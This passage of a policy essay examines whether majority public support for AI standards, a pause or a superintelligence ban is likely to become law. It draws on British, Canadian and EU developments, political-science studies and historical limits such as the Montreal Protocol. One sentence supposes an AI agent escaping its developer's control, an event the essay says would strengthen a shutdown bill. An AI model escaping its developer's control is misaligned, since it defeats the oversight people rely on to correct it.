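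Britain also depends on the companies' goodwill. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that the country's AI Security Institute tests most leading Western models before release through voluntary agreements, which no other country outside the United States can do. Narayan's October statement described weeks of work with the companies and the American government to keep this access. A law could secure it permanently, but ministers may fear losing access in the meantime if they propose one. Narayan has said Britain could legislate if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public.

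The last reason is salience. AI seemed peripheral to Burnham when he took office in July, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports his admission that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet. He spoke out after a warning letter from the AI Security Institute and a cyberattack on the department that pays benefits. He said AI tools had enabled the attack. It appears to have been misuse, which better cyber defence would address more directly than limits on superintelligence.

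### Canada

Canada came closer to passing a law on AI than Britain did. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, would have set requirements for "high-impact" systems, but the bill died in January 2025 when the government suspended Parliament. In June 2025, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would move away from "over-indexing" on warnings and regulation. In an August 2025 poll by the Canadian firm Leger, 85% of respondents said governments should regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use, though that wording makes it hard to say no.

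ControlAI's single employee in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. The group says its work led to parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, with witnesses such as the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger. It has since begun campaigning in Canada for a prohibition, which goes further than its British statement. The hearings put the subject on the record, but as in Britain, a committee can't make the government introduce a bill.

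### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the strictest law on frontier AI in any of these places. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission and then:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
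- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on sale by then have until August 2027. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must examine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

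The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is therefore €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

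The Act doesn't prohibit superintelligence, and its main weakness is its limited coverage of unreleased models. It applies when a company puts a model on the European market, and it exempts research and development before then. A developer that kept a powerful system in-house to automate its own research might therefore avoid most of the duties, at least until it released something. The code asks companies to consider risks during development, but signing it is voluntary.

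#### What the Omnibus delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review, it delayed the duties on "high-risk" uses of AI by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The duties on the most capable models kept their original dates. The Omnibus also banned AI tools for making intimate images of people without their consent and images of child sexual abuse, from December 2026.

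#### How far public opinion explains the Act

In a 2017 Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, 88% of respondents agreed that robots and AI need careful management. That helps explain why an AI law was acceptable, and the European Parliament passed one by 523 votes to 46. But it can't explain the law's rules on frontier models, because the Commission's 2021 proposal had none. Lawmakers added them after general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT arrived.

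Institutions explain more. The European Commission's job is to propose laws for the single market, and differing national AI rules would have divided that market. Most of the companies that would bear the cost were American, so fewer European politicians had a local firm to defend. As Olson would predict, France, Germany and Italy, with their own AI start-ups in mind, tried in November 2023 to replace binding duties on these models with codes of conduct.

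Germany has continued to press for lighter rules. In November 2025 it joined France in calling for a one-year delay to the high-risk duties, and the Omnibus delayed most of them by more than a year. ControlAI has also begun briefing German lawmakers, again with one employee, but Germany influences frontier AI mainly through its vote in Brussels.

### Surveys across countries

The countries most worried about AI do not always have the strictest AI laws. In the spring of 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Americans and Italians were the most likely to be mainly concerned, at 50%, and South Koreans the least, at 16%. Yet the United States has no national AI law, while South Korea has had one since January 2026, with safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Someone excited about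 AI in daily life could still want strict rules for superintelligence.

The preference for safety that Lundgren and Tallberg found across seven countries also fits the view that differences in law come mostly from institutions.

There is even less evidence from China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population, and people there may hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes. Someone who likes AI products may still fear losing control of a superintelligence, so the result is weak evidence of whether the Chinese public would accept a treaty to prevent one.

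## When majority support has produced law, and when it has not

When about 80% of Americans favoured a change in federal policy between 1981 and 2002, they got it within four years only about 43% of the time. Narrow majorities got the change they wanted about 30% of the time. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page calculated both figures in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), using 1,779 proposals that pollsters had asked national samples about. Majorities who wanted to keep existing policy got their way more often, because the American system gives opponents many chances to stop a bill.

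Mandatory AI standards have roughly that level of support. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 78% of likely voters chose them over no regulation. But their chances of becoming law are probably lower than 43%. The 1,779 proposals were fairly prominent, because pollsters mostly ask about policies already in the news, whereas only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the top issue in October.

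### Whose preferences predict policy

For each proposal, Gilens and Page estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, whose households made about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups. Then they used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much one factor matters when the others stay the same.

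The wishes of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted policy when considered separately, but once all three were considered together, those of average citizens seemed to make almost no difference. A proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens wanted it. The chance rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent grew from 20% to 80%, and from 16% to 47% as interest groups went from strongly against to strongly in favour.

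Bashir (2015) showed that Gilens and Page's method could easily miss average citizens' influence on law, so their result does not establish that AI polls are nearly useless for predicting it. The method can miss this influence because average and affluent people mostly want the same things. Even after Gilens and Page's corrections, the correlation between the two groups' preferences was 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. Bashir created artificial data in which average citizens had about half as much influence as the affluent, and the method still put their influence at practically zero in more than 20% of trials. In the real data, the two groups took opposite sides 185 times, and average citizens got their way in 47% of those cases.

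Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found another fault. In earlier work, Gilens had looked only at proposals on which the support of different income groups differed by more than 10 points. On the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, under *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires ...”?* (2026), a reader explained the problem with four imaginary policies:

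| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |

Suppose politicians give both groups equal weight. Policies 2 and 3 then have the same chance of passing, since average support for each is 50%. An analyst who looked only at those two would see support among the poor rise from 30% to 70% with no change in the chance of passing, and would wrongly conclude that politicians ignored the poor. Enns argues that the real data have a related flaw, Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within separate groups of data disappears when the groups are combined. When he treated the public as a single group, its wishes predicted policy about as well as interest groups' positions did.

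Enns and Gilens had disagreed about this before. In *Relative policy support and coincidental representation*, Enns argued that policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle class, because the middle class and the affluent usually like the same policies most. Gilens replied, in a passage Enns quotes in *Reconsidering the Middle*, that policy doesn't match middle-class wishes often enough to leave middle-income Americans satisfied.

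Gelman asked whether Enns's correction changes the political conclusion much, since the rich still seem to have more influence. Enns agreed that the very rich probably do, but said these data can't be used to show it. A household at the 90th percentile could be two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. The donors behind Leading the Future are far richer, and none of this research measures their influence.

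The safest conclusion is that public opinion has some effect on federal policy and that organised groups have at least a comparable effect. An AI bill that most voters support and most lobbyists oppose would therefore be unlikely to pass, though it could.

### How much salience helps

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with law on 39 policies in all 50 states. National polls include too few people from small states to measure opinion there, so Lax and Phillips estimated the views of each demographic group and weighted them by the group's share of the state's population. State policy matched majority opinion 48% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and more often on prominent issues.

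A later article, *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, tracked seven prominent questions on health care and immigration and found that the gap between opinion and policy had narrowed somewhat. States were more likely to change a policy to fit opinion when the majority was large.

Matsusaka (2024) measured public opinion with real votes instead of estimates. In some states, citizens can collect signatures to force a referendum on a law the legislature has passed. He compared each district's referendum results on 32 such laws in nine states with the 4,094 votes legislators had cast on them, and found that legislators had sided with their district's majority 66% of the time. That figure may be too low for ordinary bills, because laws that provoke a referendum are unusually controversial. In the published version, Matsusaka (2025) notes that researchers who compare specific policies with opinion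 find a match only about half the time. The two results are compatible because a legislator's vote is only one step towards a law.

The sociologist Paul Burstein has reviewed decades of studies on how public opinion affects policy. In those studies, opinion had a substantial effect, which was larger on issues the public considered important. But researchers prefer to study prominent issues, so the published record probably overstates how much opinion matters on obscure ones. In a later book, Burstein argued for studying a representative sample of policies instead.

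AI safety has been an obscure issue for most of its history. Enns cites the political scientists Yosef Bhatti and Robert Erikson, who argue that politicians can ignore a majority only if its members don't notice or don't care enough to act. Until 2026 both were largely true of voters who wanted limits on frontier AI. The exit poll suggests that more voters now care about AI in some form, but the House has not voted on an audit bill, so they have no such vote by which to judge their representative.

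### Focusing events

A disaster can draw attention to an obscure issue within days. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studied hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", meaning sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest worse harm to come, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. Birkland found that these events changed policy most where organised experts or campaigners were ready to use them. Scientists and engineers had proposals ready for earthquakes, while hurricanes had few such advocates.

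The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill shows how quickly an existing proposal can become law after a disaster. Congress had argued over oil spill liability for well over a decade when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later, after both chambers approved the final text unanimously.

John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a "policy window" opens when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the politics are favourable, and that it closes when attention moves on or officials feel they have dealt with the problem.

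The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed the problem, and the AI Kill Switch Act followed two days later as a proposed response. But House leaders wouldn't schedule a vote, and the White House opposed regulation. Political conditions improve in January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers, but the breach will be six months old by then. The bills will still be available if something worse happens.

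The type of event also affects which bill it helps. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control would help a shutdown bill, whereas a terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a weapon would help a bill on screening users. Neither would necessarily help a ban on systems that don't exist yet.

### Why demand can fall after the first law

Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in a 1995 article on government spending. People want more of a policy when they have less than they would like, and their demand falls as government supplies it. In symbols,

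R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of policy people want, P is the amount they have, and R is how much more they ask for. American opinion on defence fits this well. In 1980 more than half of the public thought the country spent too little on its military. By the middle of the decade, after President Reagan's build-up, fewer than a fifth did.

Suppose the public's ideal level of AI regulation is 50 on an invented scale and the current level is 10, so demand for more regulation is 40. A law that raises the level to 30 cuts that demand to 20, even though nobody's ideal has changed. A mild audit law could therefore remove much of the public support for a pause or ban.

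The AI Policy Institute's poll may show such an effect, because support for a temporary ban fell sharply when standards were the alternative. But respondents were choosing between hypothetical policies, and a real law reduces demand only if people notice it. AI also differs from defence spending because the danger may grow. If more capable systems raise P* from 50 to 80, demand goes up after the law passes.

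### Five earlier attempts at a limit

#### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. By 1982 more than 70% of Americans supported a freeze in several polls, and voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held a referendum. Support dropped sharply when pollsters raised the possibility that the Soviets would cheat or end up ahead.

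The House passed a weakened, non-binding nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983, and the Senate rejected a freeze that autumn. Reagan opposed a freeze, arguing that it would lock in a Soviet advantage, and won 49 states in 1984. In 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. A treaty cutting long-range weapons followed in 1991. The freeze movement probably made arms control more attractive to Reagan, but Gorbachev's willingness to accept inspections mattered at least as much.

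A campaign for an AI pause faces the same question about China. Most voters reject the argument that competing with China requires developing AI quickly, but no pollster has asked them about a pause that China secretly breaks.

#### Background checks for gun buyers

Federal law requires licensed gun dealers to run background checks on buyers but exempts most private sellers. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, about nine in ten Americans favoured checks on all buyers. In April 2013 a proposal to extend checks to sales at gun shows and online failed in the Senate, with 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

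When Pew then asked people how they felt about the result, only 47% were angry or disappointed, and 39% were happy or relieved. David Moore's test for non-attitudes, which asks whether people would mind if their preferred policy failed, gives similar grounds for caution about polls on bicycle lanes. Opponents of gun control also had the National Rifle Association (NRA), whose members were known for voting on this issue alone.

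Lobbying explains only part of the failure. In 2016 voters in Maine rejected universal background checks on gun sales by about 52% to 48%, and voters in Nevada approved them by less than one point. After a campaign about the details of a particular law, support had fallen from 90% to about half. Congress did pass a narrower gun law in June 2022, a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, which tightened checks on buyers under 21 but still exempted most private sales.

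#### Human reproductive cloning

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Close to nine in ten Americans opposed cloning a human being, and almost nobody in Congress defended it, but no federal statute forbids human cloning.

Lawmakers couldn't agree on whether a ban on cloning children should also cover cloning embryos for medical research. The House voted in 2001 and again in 2003 to ban both. Many senators wanted to ban only the birth of a cloned child and protect the research. Opponents of abortion rejected that version because it would have required scientists to destroy the embryos. Neither version became law because each side preferred no law to the other's bill.

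Britain had already settled whether to allow cloning for research when a court ruling in November 2001 exposed a gap in its rules. Parliament passed a ban on reproductive cloning less than three weeks later.

The lack of a federal ban on human cloning in the United States has done little visible harm. The Food and Drug Administration claims authority over cloning attempts, several states have bans, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Cloning a person is also difficult and would earn little money, so few laboratories had a reason to try. Companies expect superintelligence to be very profitable, so an informal taboo would be much less likely to hold them back.

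#### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and two years later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which initially required them to halve their use of CFCs. The US Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0.

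The universal threat that Clement-Jones stressed can't explain this agreement by itself, because climate change also threatens everyone and governments have agreed on much less there. The ozone problem was more unusual in that a handful of companies made most of the chemicals and substitutes seemed achievable. American industry had fought domestic rules for years, but in 1986 its main alliance accepted international limits, partly because it feared that American companies would otherwise face stricter rules than their foreign rivals. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

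Public opinion played some part, since Americans had begun avoiding spray cans in the 1970s. But the 83 votes did not depend on a poll majority, so the case provides little evidence of how much such majorities matter.

#### Autonomous weapons

The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 74% of Americans, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats, wanted their government to work towards a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control, with an international agency to enforce it. Respondents first read arguments from both sides, and most favored a treaty even though majorities of 60–64% found the case against it convincing, including the danger of giving enemies the upper hand.

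The government opposed the treaty and was developing such weapons itself. Support had also fallen from 81% the year before, and the survey can't show why. The closest the United States has come to a limit is its unwritten understanding with China at Shenzhen, which covers only major military operations and would leave most autonomous weapons unrestricted.

### The cases beside the limits on AI

The entries in this table are judgements, and some of them would have looked different at the time.

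| Limit | Support and intensity | Organised opposition | Substitutes | Verification | Elite agreement | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | Over 70%; large, active movement | Administration, defence interests | Existing weapons | Disputed until inspections | Low | No single event | No freeze; later treaties |
| Universal gun checks | About 90%; opponents more committed | NRA | Sales continue after a check | Hard for private sales | Split by party | Sandy Hook | No federal law; some state laws |
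| Ban on reproductive cloning | Almost 90%; rarely decided votes | Little, except over research | Fertility treatment | Moderate | High on the aim, low on scope | Dolly | No federal statute; some state bans |
| CFC limits | Broad concern; little polling | Strong, then softened | In development | Fairly easy; few producers | High by 1988 | Ozone hole | Binding treaty |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | 74%; intensity unmeasured | The US government | Weapons under human control | Very hard | Low in Washington | No single event | No US-backed treaty |
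| AI standards | 78% over no regulation; low salience | Industry divided | Tested models stay on sale | Moderate, through audits | Growing in Congress | 2026 breaches | State and EU laws; no federal law |
| AI pause | 63% over no regulation, 21% over standards | Most of the industry, White House | Existing models | Moderate for large training runs | Low | 2026 breaches | Bills only |
| Ban on superintelligence | 68% when combined with a pause; 30% said "never" | Most of the industry, White House | Specialised AI | Hard; no agreed test | Very low | 2026 breaches | Bills only |

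A pause is easier to verify than a ban because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could look for. But a developer could also improve its models with better algorithms, which leave inspectors much less to find.

### How far to trust the comparison

Five cases can't show which features cause a limit to succeed. Six features, each present or absent, make 64 combinations, and five cases cover at most five of them. Only the Montreal Protocol clearly succeeded as a binding national and international limit, so anything that sets it apart from the other four, including accidents of history, can look like the reason.

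The choice of cases also affects the conclusion. People remember the freeze and background checks because opinion and law differed so sharply, and they forget popular bills that passed without a fight. Adding the 1962 drug law would make standards look more promising. Senator Estes Kefauver had struggled for years to strengthen drug regulation. In July 1962, Americans learned that a government reviewer had kept thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects abroad, off their market. Within three months, President Kennedy signed a law requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it.

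Hindsight also distorts the entries. The ozone entry "Substitutes in development" depended on the prospect of regulation. Du Pont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when limits seemed to be coming. An observer in 1984 might have written "none". Someone who now believes that AI companies have no safe alternative to racing ahead could be making the same mistake as that observer.

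These cases are more useful where they match evidence from larger samples, as they do on the influence of interest groups. Gilens and Page found that a proposal's chances of adoption depended heavily on whether interest groups supported or opposed it, and Enns's reanalysis supports this. The Montreal Protocol advanced after industry stopped opposing international limits, while background checks for gun buyers faced a determined lobby throughout. By that measure, standards have an advantage over a pause or a ban, because some leading AI developers have asked for binding rules but almost none have asked for a halt.

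The size of the majority seems to matter less. The two most lopsided majorities in the table, on gun checks and cloning, produced no federal statute. This is consistent with the finding that lopsided majorities help in the states, because a minority can stop a bill at more points in Congress than in a state legislature. Presidents mattered in both arms control cases. Reagan blocked the freeze and later signed a treaty, and successive administrations could develop autonomous weapons regardless of public opinion.

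The cloning debate shows that lawmakers can agree that something must never happen and still fail to pass a law because they disagree about related research. A ban on superintelligence could face the same problem. The bill from Sanders and Casar also restricts other advanced AI, so opponents can vote against the bill without defending superintelligence. A narrower bill would avoid that problem but would do less to stop developers from getting close to superintelligence.

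The Montreal Protocol also didn't need public demand for action to stay high after it was signed. Its first limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, but it required regular scientific reviews and let a two-thirds majority of members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered, with binding effect on all members. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, without waiting for another ozone hole or a new wave of public anger. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, officials could adjust the thresholds only to loosen the law.
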